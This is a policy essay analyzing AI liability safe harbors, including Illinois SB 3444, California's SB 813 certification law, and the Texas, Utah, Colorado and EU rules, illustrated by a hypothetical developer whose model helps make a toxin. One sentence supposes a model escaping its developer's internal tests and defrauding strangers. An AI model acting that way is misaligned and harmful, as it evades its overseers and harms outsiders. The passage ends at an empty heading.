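A hypothetical company, Halden, publishes a protocol that covers all seven topics. Under the protocol, two employees will test each new model for biological risks by spending a day asking it for help with making a weapon. If the answers would really help an amateur, Halden "may" add safeguards. Neither employee is a biologist. They find nothing alarming, and Halden publishes a one-page report and releases the model. Other developers hire specialists and spend weeks testing for the same risks. Six months later, someone uses Halden's model to make a toxin that kills 150 people. A specialist would have found the dangerous answers within days.

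Under ordinary negligence law, the families have a good argument. Other companies' tests are evidence of what reasonable care requires, and the families can probably show that better tests would have revealed the problem. Halden could still dispute whether it had a duty to prevent a stranger's crime, but a jury might well find that it was careless.

Under SB 3444, the families would probably lose. Halden published its protocol, followed it and reported the result. The quality of the test would matter only as evidence of recklessness. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and Halden did not know its model was dangerous. A claim that the model was a defective product would also fail, because the protection covered every kind of liability for critical harms.

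Suppose Halden had instead promised a month of testing by outside biologists, then stopped after three weeks to meet a launch date. It would have taken far more care but lost its protection because it had broken its own protocol. A company's lawyers would therefore recommend promising as little as possible.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports similar criticisms from two law professors. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, and thought intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil, who favors stronger liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers nearly total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

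### Why OpenAI supported the bill, then disowned its main provision

OpenAI publicly backed SB 3444 in the spring of 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, testified that differing state rules could create friction "without meaningfully improving safety," and that state laws work best when they lead toward a common federal system. According to PPC Land, a spokesperson added that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill's alternative routes fit Niedermeyer's argument, since a developer could have used one set of commitments in several places. But common rules do not require immunity, because Illinois could have accepted the EU code or a federal testing agreement as proof of compliance with a safety law without shielding developers from lawsuits.

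Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should hold companies accountable, not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. That suggests the bill would have been hard to defend in public, but the poll question, as Wisor described it, left out the conditions developers would have to meet. Respondents might have judged a conditional exemption less harshly.

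In April, Cunningham expected to change the bill and thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping relief from liability, according to PPC Land's summary of a Politico report.

"We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," OpenAI's Niedermeyer wrote in May, in testimony published in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

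This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 did not require anyone to publish a protocol or a report. It only made publication a condition of protection, and it treated the European and federal routes the same way. Without the safe harbor, the bill would have contained almost nothing for OpenAI to support. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI," according to Transformer.

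The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. The legislature's record of the bill, *AI Model Safety* (2026), shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, after several extensions of its committee deadline. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed it in committee in July. It will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers revive it. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6 and which requires published safety frameworks and independent audits (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

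### Can disclosure replace lawsuits?

Supporters of trading legal protection for disclosure expect the disclosure to make developers more careful. Customers could avoid products with poor records, and courts could hold developers to what they had published. How well this works depends on who reads the documents and what they can do in response.

Customers are most likely to use disclosures under the RISE Act. A doctor who might face a malpractice suit has a reason to read a model card and choose a product with a good one. If she ignores a published warning, her patient has a stronger case against her. A developer whose card reveals frequent errors could therefore lose sales. But the doctor has less financial reason to worry about mistakes that a careful doctor would miss, because she would not be liable for them. The developer is best placed to prevent these mistakes.

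Customers offer much less protection against catastrophes, which mostly harm outsiders. Halden's customers had no special reason to worry about a biological attack, since using the model put them at no greater risk than anyone else.

Courts can use disclosures only if someone can bring a case. Without SB 3444, the families could compare Halden's one-day test with its competitors' published protocols and argue that it had fallen behind the industry. Under the bill, that comparison would help them little, because Halden would only have to follow its own protocol. So critics are largely right that immunity removes the lawsuits that would use the disclosures. Some cases would survive, such as one alleging that a company had lied about following its protocol. The RISE Act would allow more lawsuits, because a client could argue that the developer's model card was worse than those of its peers.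 But neither bill would let a plaintiff win just by proving that the developer was careless. And if immunity ended a case early, internal records like the warning email in Doyle's case might never become public.

The best argument for the trade is that fear of lawsuits discourages candor. A developer that publishes a list of its model's flaws gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew about them. Its lawyers may advise it to publish less, or to avoid tests that might produce bad results. Immunity reduces this fear, and the RISE Act makes disclosure of known failures a condition of protection. But both bills withhold protection for recklessness, which is easiest to prove with a record showing that the company knew of a serious danger. A company that never tests for the danger has no such record, so developers still have a reason to avoid testing. The RISE Act, unlike SB 3444, limits this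 problem by requiring model cards to match those of industry peers, which would expose a developer that tested much less than others.

A legislature could encourage candor with less harm to victims by protecting the disclosure instead of the conduct. For example, it could stop plaintiffs from using a published list of flaws to prove negligence, but let them prove it with other evidence. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs that a company makes after an accident, partly so that fear of lawsuits does not discourage repairs.

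Published documents may also benefit the public even if no customer or court uses them, because researchers and regulators can learn from them. The RISE Act offers more here than SB 3444 did, because California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and New York will from January 1, 2027, but neither state's law covers the hidden prompts and training instructions that make up a model specification. Kokotajlo's remaining reservation was that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret. This is a serious weakness, because professionals already take some of the blame for errors in their work. If a developer expects to pay little in damages anyway, it may value secrecy more than immunity.

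## Should passing a private safety certification protect a developer?

Halden, the hypothetical company whose model helped someone make a toxin, could have earned protection under SB 3444 by following a protocol it wrote itself. Under a certification scheme, an outside body would write the standard and check that Halden met it. Legislators in several US states have considered this idea since 2025. California enacted a version in September 2026, after removing the legal protection that was originally the main reward for certification.

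Most proposals follow the same steps:

1. The government licenses private certifiers after considering their expertise and their independence from AI companies.
2. Each certifier sets its own safety standard.
3. A developer that wants to take part chooses a certifier and submits to an audit.
4. If the developer passes, it receives a certificate that protects it in some lawsuits.
5. The certifier can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops meeting the standard, and the government can withdraw the license of a certifier that does its job badly.

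Recent bills call the certifier an independent verification organization (IVO). Early drafts in California called it a multistakeholder regulatory organization.

### From regulatory markets to Ball's framework

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a similar system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would license several private regulators in each field. Companies would compare them on cost and efficiency and could switch between them. Hadfield and Clark expected these regulators to develop new methods of oversight, some using AI.

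In their system, a company has to choose a regulator. Ball, who names their paper as one of his main inspirations, makes participation voluntary. To attract developers, he offers a safe harbor from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing a model. A government commission would license the certifiers, and each certifier would audit its developers once a year. Ball would have them certify whole companies instead of single models, because developers now update their models almost weekly.

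The safe harbor would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also not block claims under statutes, such as consumer protection laws, or claims over a developer's own use of a model. If a model escaped from a company's internal tests and defrauded strangers, the victims could sue. Ann Doyle could also sue, since she did not misuse the chatbot when she asked it about her sedative.

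The families in the Halden case would face the safe harbor, but they would have a better chance than under SB 3444. A certifier might have rejected Halden's one-day test by two employees who were not biologists. If it had approved the test, the families could still argue gross negligence, an extreme failure of care. Gross negligence is usually easier to prove than recklessness because the families would not need to show that Halden knew about the danger.

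Ball limits the protection to misuse because he sees AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and he thinks suing a developer over a customer's scam makes no more sense. But he also says that only the developer can take primary responsibility for certain precautions, including monitoring a model for illicit requests and making its safeguards hard to defeat. A phone company has much less control over what its customers say to each other. Ball would answer that developers have to earn the protection, and that many platform industries are also heavily regulated.

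Ball adds that lawsuits are a wasteful way to compensate people. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But unlike that program, his framework gives injured people no other way to be paid. Halden's victims could sue the person who made the toxin, but that person probably couldn't compensate 150 families.

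Ball is open to weaker protection. One option is a full safe harbor for smaller accidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above that. SB 3444, by contrast, protected developers only from liability for the largest accidents. Ball's version would keep some pressure on rich developers to prevent accidents that cause between $500 million and the tens of billions they could afford to pay, but would remove it for smaller accidents, where lawsuits work best. Another option is to replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption for every tort claim, although Ball expects that some developers would then decline to join.

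### How California's SB 813 lost its reward

SB 813 was originally a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In March 2025 State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, replaced its contents with a certification scheme for AI. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, proposed the new version.

The March version gave a defendant an affirmative defense to claims for injury or property damage if a designated body had certified the AI product at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The bill therefore went much further than Ball's framework, since it covered ordinary use as well as misuse and protected reckless developers. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee staff's analysis for an April hearing, described the result as "near total immunity."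 The staff read the defense as covering even companies that merely used a certified product. In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian, whose family cannot sue the company or the developer.

Doyle would have lost too. The internal email in her case shows carelessness, perhaps recklessness, but not an intention to hurt anyone.

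The safeguards on the certifiers were weak. The state attorney general would choose them but could not change the plans they submitted, and each certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

Consumer groups and the technology industry both opposed the bill. Consumer lawyers and children's advocates objected to the near immunity it would give developers. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague, and TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies. Both trade groups also disliked that the bill excluded industry from the certifiers.

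In response to the committee's concerns, McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Companies that only used a certified product would no longer benefit. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which analyzed the May text, a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it. Doyle's email would probably have been enough to do so. The presumption concerned only the developer's care, so it would probably not have helped against a claim that the chatbot was a defective product.

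The weaker bill passed the Judiciary Committee 10–0 but did not leave the Appropriations Committee that year. In October 2025, Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, said a refined version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The January 5, 2026 text contained no legal protection.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), the analysis that senators received before their vote, gives no reason for the change and still includes an old estimate of what the presumption would cost the courts. The lists of supporters and opponents suggest an explanation. The protection had angered consumer groups without winning over the trade associations, so McNerney lost little support by dropping it. In January the only registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. By July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and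 Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), groups such as Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction had joined them, and the consumer lawyers were no longer listed as opponents. The bill had changed in other ways by then, so the removal may not fully explain these shifts.

TechNet remained opposed, and its January letter complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives."

The bill shrank again before it passed. The June version would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and a more advanced one for safety. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. McNerney removed the commission and its standards on August 24, according to a letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.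 The group welcomed those changes but still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

### What incentive remains in California

The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. No developer has to hire one. The law contains no provision for a certificate that protects its holder, and the agency must publish a statement that the state is not endorsing any AI system.

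The only protection left is a sentence about evidence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider that an audit was carried out under a standard identified through the law, but the audit does not settle the case. An Assembly committee added the first version of this sentence in July. This kind of protection is the weakest of the five and is close to the ordinary rule that compliance with a standard is evidence of care.

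The wording refers to an audit taking place, not to the developer passing it, so if an audit found problems, Doyle could use it against the developer. The sentence also depends on the agency identifying a standard, but the Business Software Alliance pointed out that the bill did not explain who would do this or how. With the commission gone, developers may wait some time to learn which audits count.

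The same trade group worried that the sentence would push companies into buying audits defensively. A jury that hears about a competitor's audit may wonder why the defendant did not get one. Under the law, failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, but the law doesn't stop a plaintiff from mentioning that there was no audit. This pressure may be the strongest incentive left in the law. But developers would be buying audits to avoid looking careless, so they would have little reason to choose demanding ones.

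The Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 that the trust a certificate creates among businesses, consumers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. This approach would avoid taking anything from victims, but it depends on buyers knowing which certificates deserve trust.

### Ohio, Minnesota, Connecticut and Virginia

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), which suggests that no other state had enacted a full equivalent by September 2026. Some bills in other states offered larger rewards.

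Ohio's House Bill 628 would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and create an advisory council in the attorney general's office, according to Maisva's *H.B. 628* (2026), an analysis for the state legislature. A developer that completed the process would gain a rebuttable presumption in court. Fathom's Lauren Wilson, who testified for the bill in March 2026, also described "opportunities to cure," or chances to fix a problem before facing a penalty. She expected schools and health-care buyers to be among the first to look for certified products, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing. The bill is in a House committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*, and it will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it first.

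The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), introduced in March, contains a more carefully drafted protection. It would create a rebuttable presumption "against liability," which seems to cover claims about defective products as well as negligence. But the presumption would apply only if the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and had verified in that product. If an IVO had checked Doyle's chatbot only for child safety, the certificate would not affect her case. If it had checked the chatbot's medical advice, she would have to overcome the presumption on both of her claims. The bill does not specify how much evidence she would need, so the courts would have to decide how much the presumption protects developers.

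Connecticut legislators have considered the idea in HB 5222. In a letter that the California Assembly committee quoted in July 2026, TechNet listed a pilot program in another Connecticut bill, SB 5, among the frameworks that states were pursuing, but it did not mention any legal protection in that program. Virginia opted for a study, with a report due on November 1, 2026.

### Speed and expertise

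Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* presents private certification as a faster and more expert alternative to direct regulation. Legislatures move slowly and know little about AI, whereas certifiers could employ specialists and update their standards as the technology changes. Revising them would help keep a safe harbor from protecting outdated methods. The industry prefers to use established standards bodies, which are slow. In arguing for them, the Chamber of Commerce described a process in which thousands of experts work toward consensus "over many years."

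Minnesota's bill would let an IVO change its tests and requirements immediately by notifying the state commerce commissioner, who would then have six months to reject the change. An IVO could also use this rule to relax its requirements. Suppose it drops a test in January, certifies a chatbot in February, and the commissioner rejects the change in June. Someone injured by the chatbot in April would probably still face the presumption, because it depends on whether the product had been verified at the time of the injury.

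Hiring specialists also creates conflicts of interest. Ball accepts that many people who understand frontier models come from the companies that build them and may own shares in them. He suggests making these specialists sell their shares, or limiting the proportion of a certifier's staff who have worked in the industry. A strict limit would protect the certifier's independence but leave it fewer experts to hire.

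The government would still need its own expertise under private certification, because officials who can't judge a model would also struggle to judge a certifier's plan for doing so. In Minnesota, each IVO would propose its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, and the state would have to decide whether that definition was good enough. The Business Software Alliance raised a similar problem with California's SB 813, which tells the agency to consider an applicant's technical expertise and conflicts of interest but does not require any minimum experience, outside accreditation or independently validated methods. The agency could still add such requirements before 2028.

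### Will certifiers compete to be lenient?

Fathom expects competition to reward safety, because careful companies would gain a market advantage. The Judiciary Committee's staff instead expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards. Certifiers need clients, and a developer that mainly wants legal protection will prefer the certifier with the least demanding requirements.

Under Ball's main safeguard, the government could revoke a lax certifier's license if one of its clients caused a major accident. All of the certifier's clients would then lose their protection, so each developer has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

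The earlier example suggests how strong this threat would have to be. Suppose a strict certifier requires the richer developer to spend $12 million on care, while a lenient one requires only $5 million, saving it $7 million. At the lower level of care, the developer would expect to pay $20 million in damages if it had no protection. It will choose the strict certifier only if it thinks there is more than a 35% chance that the lenient one will have lost its license by the time of an accident, since 35% of $20 million is $7 million. Governments rarely close firms that regulators favor at such a high rate, and a developer whose certifier lost its license could move to another one.

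Revocation would be a stronger threat if it also removed protection for accidents that had already happened, but Ball does not propose this. Under the first two versions of SB 813, protection depended on whether the product was certified when the injury occurred, so a later revocation would not have helped the victim.

Ball intends revocation only for serious misconduct, which is fair but makes revocation less likely. If most of the industry used one certifier, revoking its license would expose all of those developers to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate even after a disaster. Minnesota's bill would limit this discretion by requiring the commissioner to revoke a license if a verified product caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, although the commissioner could first let the IVO fix the problem. This would give certifiers a strong reason to be careful,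 but it could also punish a good certifier for bad luck, since a product with an acceptable level of risk will sometimes cause harm.

Reputation may also help. Ball thinks developers will value a trusted certificate when they sell to large companies in regulated industries. Those customers might pay attention to which certifier issued it. A developer that cares only about lawsuits would not care which certifier it used, because under the laws proposed so far a certificate from a lenient certifier protects it just as well in court as one from a strict certifier.

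### A patchwork of certificates

TechNet argued in July 2026 that each state would develop its own version of best practice, and that some of these versions might conflict. Fathom's reply is that states could recognize each other's certificates, as they do with driver's licenses, and that a federal agency could later take over the system. (A discussion draft of a federal bill, released in June 2026, would license IVOs nationally.)

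If states recognized each other's certificates, that would solve much of the problem, but the bills do little to encourage it. California's law directs the agency to align its criteria with existing frameworks and accept similar audits "to the extent practicable." Minnesota's calls for each IVO to explain how it will coordinate with other authorities. Neither requires the state to accept a certificate from elsewhere. Legal protection would be harder to share than an audit, because even if California recognized a Minnesota IVO's work, the developer would still get only California's rule of evidence in a case under California law.

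### Who should bear the cost of a bad certificate?

The Consumer Attorneys of California made the strongest argument against legal protection in a 2025 letter to the Judiciary Committee. It argued that a developer that follows a certifier's good standard can already use that fact to show that it took reasonable care. On this view, legal protection matters most when the standard is inadequate, and injured people should not lose their claims because of an inadequate standard.

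The argument applies most strongly to the March 2025 version of SB 813. Under that version, a developer would have kept its defense even if the certifier had made an obvious mistake. The certifier's only penalty would have been losing its designation, which would not have helped cover Doyle's medical bills.

This argument is less convincing against a presumption, because a victim can still win by showing that the standard was poor. But she needs evidence to do that, and the developer and the certifier have most of it. Under California's May 2025 version, Doyle could use the email to overcome the presumption only if she knew the email existed. Much would depend on whether a judge let her demand the company's records first. A legislature could reduce this problem by giving anyone who sues over a certified product access to the certifier's full audit report. Minnesota's bill requires IVOs to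 keep their records for ten years but does not give injured people a right to see them.

The consumer lawyers also overlook developers that have not yet decided whether to join. A careless company may not pay for an audit if all it gains is the chance that a jury will give it credit for following a standard. Freedman told Axios that certification would not remove all risk but would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard." If he is right, some victims would lose compensation, but fewer people would be injured. He would be right only if certifiers demanded more than developers already do and the developers that most needed to improve joined.

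## Which protections for compliant developers are already law?

The protections that legislatures have enacted concern penalties from regulators, so they mostly avoid the conflict between developers and injured people. Texas, Utah and the EU each make it easier for developers that meet a standard to deal with regulators. None of these protections would stop Ann Doyle from suing over her seizure. Colorado enacted similar protections in 2024 but repealed them in 2026, before they took effect.

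### Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, as well as companies elsewhere whose products Texans use. Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and a company that has committed one can still avoid a penalty in two ways. It can fix the violation within 60 days of receiving notice, or it can show that it discovered the violation through one of four routes:

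- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes that a violation has occurred;
- testing, including red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

The profile is a 2024 supplement to the AI RMF that lists risks particular to generative AI and suggests responses. For the Texas defense, the framework matters only to a company that relies on an internal review, and one that found the problem through red-teaming doesn't need it. The defense is therefore not a general reward for following NIST. The act refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST's revisions will update the standard without a new vote in Texas.

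These protections are generous, but the act prohibits very little. A private developer violates it mainly by doing harm on purpose, such as by building a system to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate illegally. A discriminatory result does not by itself prove intent. A developer that carelessly releases a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about sedatives has not broken the act.

The defense is poorly suited to a law about intent because a company rarely needs red-teaming to learn what it intended, though it might help if an employee had acted without the company's knowledge. The act also creates a rebuttable presumption that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter," although nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. Every defendant gets this presumption, so it doesn't reward anything. Both provisions probably survive from an earlier draft,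 which imposed a duty of care like Colorado's.

Another gap in the text is that a defendant must discover the violation but does not have to act on it. Read literally, the defense would protect a company that discovered a violation through testing and left the system running. Even a letter from the attorney general might count as feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. A court would probably resist both readings, but it would have to add a condition that the legislature left out.

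To use the right to cure, a company must fix the problem, document the fix and change its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Because the act doesn't exclude deliberate violations, a company that set out to discriminate also gets 60 days to stop. If it doesn't stop, it owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for each it could not. A continuing violation costs up to $40,000 a day, or $1.2 million over 30 days. Penalties of this size are a small threat to the largest developers, so the protection is worth little to them.

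It is unclear whether any company has used these protections. The act doesn't require the attorney general to publish notices of violation or the responses to them, so a company could cure a violation without the public learning of it.

### Utah's defense for mental health chatbots

Utah's protection covers far fewer companies and requires much more of them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (HB 452, 2025) applies to chatbots that hold conversations like those between a patient and a therapist. It covers such a chatbot only if the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. A general-purpose chatbot could therefore qualify if people reasonably believed it could provide therapy.

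A supplier gains an affirmative defense if it writes a safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. (The bill's opening summary mentions "rebuttable presumptions," but its operative text creates only the defense.) The policy must state what the chatbot is for and what it can and cannot do, and it must describe 15 procedures. Among other things, the supplier has to explain how it:

- involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot;
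- responds in real time when a user is in acute danger;
- puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit;
- tests, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human.

The supplier must also keep records of the underlying models, the training data and its continuing work on safety.

The statute is more demanding than SB 3444, the Illinois bill that let developers choose their own tests and thresholds, because it sets a level of safety by comparison with a human therapist. But it does not specify how to measure the risk of human therapy, so each supplier can pick its own method, and a lenient one may be hard to challenge.

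Nobody has to approve the policy before the supplier relies on it. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) requires the supplier to pay $400, certify that its policy meets the requirements, and acknowledge that it might not qualify for the defense if the policy falls short. A supplier may therefore learn whether its policy was good enough only when it needs the protection, which removes much of the certainty that makes a safe harbor attractive.

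The supplier must have followed every requirement of its own policy at the time of the alleged violation, so it can lose the defense by making an ambitious promise and failing to keep it. Halden, the hypothetical developer in the Illinois example, had the same reason to promise little. Utah limits the problem by prescribing the topics the policy must cover, but a supplier can still choose modest procedures for each.

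The defense applies only to claims under two subsections of Utah's professional licensing law, which cover unlawful and unprofessional conduct. Such conduct includes practicing a profession without a license, a risk for a company whose product talks like a therapist. That charge could end the business, so the protection may be valuable though narrow.

The defense does not cover HB 452's own rules, which restrict advertising and the sharing of users' data and require the chatbot to disclose that it is not human. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation of those rules, even if the supplier has a good policy. The defense also does not apply to ordinary negligence or product liability claims. If a chatbot's advice leads to a user's death, the family can sue, and the supplier can offer its policy only as evidence of care.

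The state has accepted filings since May 7, 2025, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot* page. The state classifies the filings as public records, but it is unclear how many companies have filed or whether any has raised the defense. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) also covers a simpler safe harbor, for generative AI that discloses it is not human.

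### How Colorado's protections disappeared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. It would have required developers of these systems, and businesses that deployed them, to take reasonable care to prevent illegal discrimination. The act softened this vague duty with a rebuttable presumption and an affirmative defense.

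Suppose a developer sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants, and it unfairly ranks older people lower. If the attorney general sued, the developer could show that it had taken the steps listed in the act: giving employers documents on the tool's data, testing and limitations, publishing a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination, and reporting known risks to the state. The court would then presume that the developer had taken reasonable care.

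The affirmative defense was stronger but harder to qualify for. The developer had to discover the bias through user feedback, red-teaming or internal review, cure it, and comply with a recognized risk framework. The text listed the NIST framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, so a developer relying on those two apparently needed both, although an equivalent framework or one chosen by the attorney general also qualified. Unlike the Texas defense, this one required the developer to fix the problem and to comply with a framework however it discovered the bias.

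Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. A rejected applicant could bring a claim under anti-discrimination law, and the developer could not use either protection against it.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite expressing reservations, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes what happened next. Polis and other leaders immediately called for changes. Legislators could not agree on any in 2025, but they postponed the act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. A working group that Polis created in October 2025 proposed a replacement in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word.

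A federal court also temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 act on April 27, 2026, while a legal challenge continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

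The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removed the duty of reasonable care and the protections tied to it. A presumption that a company took reasonable care has no use if the law no longer requires care. The affirmative defense similarly reassured companies that were unsure what the duty required. The new duties are mostly straightforward tasks. A developer must give its customers specified information about the system. A business that uses AI in rejecting someone must explain the decision within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon concludes that losing the defenses matters less than it seems, because companies need them less when the obligations are clear.

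Colorado's act gives companies 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. Companies that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly can lose this chance, and the cure provision expires in 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must report every year how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies failed to cure their violations in time. Texas doesn't require this reporting.

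The new act states twice that complying with it is not a defense under other laws, and it does not change product liability law. In a discrimination suit, the developer of the ranking tool would be liable only for its share of the fault, and only if the employer had used the tool as intended. This limits a developer's liability as a way of dividing blame, not as a reward for meeting a safety standard.

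Colorado's reversal shows that companies that invest in compliance to earn a future reward risk losing that reward. Shook, Hardy & Bacon note that many companies had probably already adopted procedures that the law no longer requires. Some of that work may still be useful, but it no longer protects them in Colorado.

The state removed the duty along with the protection, but a legislature could instead repeal a safe harbor and leave the liability in place, which would be worse for developers. The poorer developer in the earlier worked example would spend $5 million on care to escape $6 million in expected damages. If the protection were repealed after it had spent the money, it would still face $2.4 million in expected damages, so it would refuse to join if it thought the chance of repeal was above about 42%. A legislature could reassure developers by guaranteeing protection for models released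 before any repeal, though it would then be stuck with a standard that might turn out to be poor.

### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers and offers them easier ways to prove compliance. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, the main reward is the presumption of conformity under Article 40. If a system meets a harmonized standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

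A harmonized standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Committees of experts draft it, and national standards bodies vote on it. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A certificate under an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create the presumption by itself.

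A developer that follows a harmonized standard can point to a detailed specification, rather than having to work out what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" requires and persuade the authorities that its answer is right. The authorities can still show that the system breaks the law, and the presumption does not cover duties that the standard leaves out. For some biometric systems, a developer that fully applies the relevant standards can also assess its own product; otherwise, it must have an outside body do it.

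The Commission requested the standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. Companies then faced legal duties without the specifications that were supposed to explain them, so the EU postponed the duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moved the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, it moved them from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the new dates.

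Colorado and the EU both delayed their start dates. The EU kept its basic arrangement of duties and standards, so developers that prepared early there have lost only time. Those that prepared early in Colorado lost the reward for complying.

### What signing the EU's code of practice is worth

Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, can already use the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, requires a safety framework, a report on each model's risks and, in most cases, evaluation by independent outsiders.

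Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the act's duties either way. A developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard exists, but following it neither creates a presumption of conformity nor conclusively proves that the developer has obeyed the act. Signatories get a less formal benefit. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, regulators will focus on whether they keep their commitments. A developer that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

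Signing the code may also reduce a fine. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets the amount, but doesn't specify a discount. A signatory that ignored its commitments would have a weak case for leniency.

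Companies have used this reward. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. We can't tell from this list how much the code changed anyone's conduct, because several signatories already published safety frameworks, and careful developers have the least to lose by joining. But the EU's design has an advantage over SB 3444, because a developer that declines the reward still has to meet the underlying duties.

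### Compensation claims in Europe

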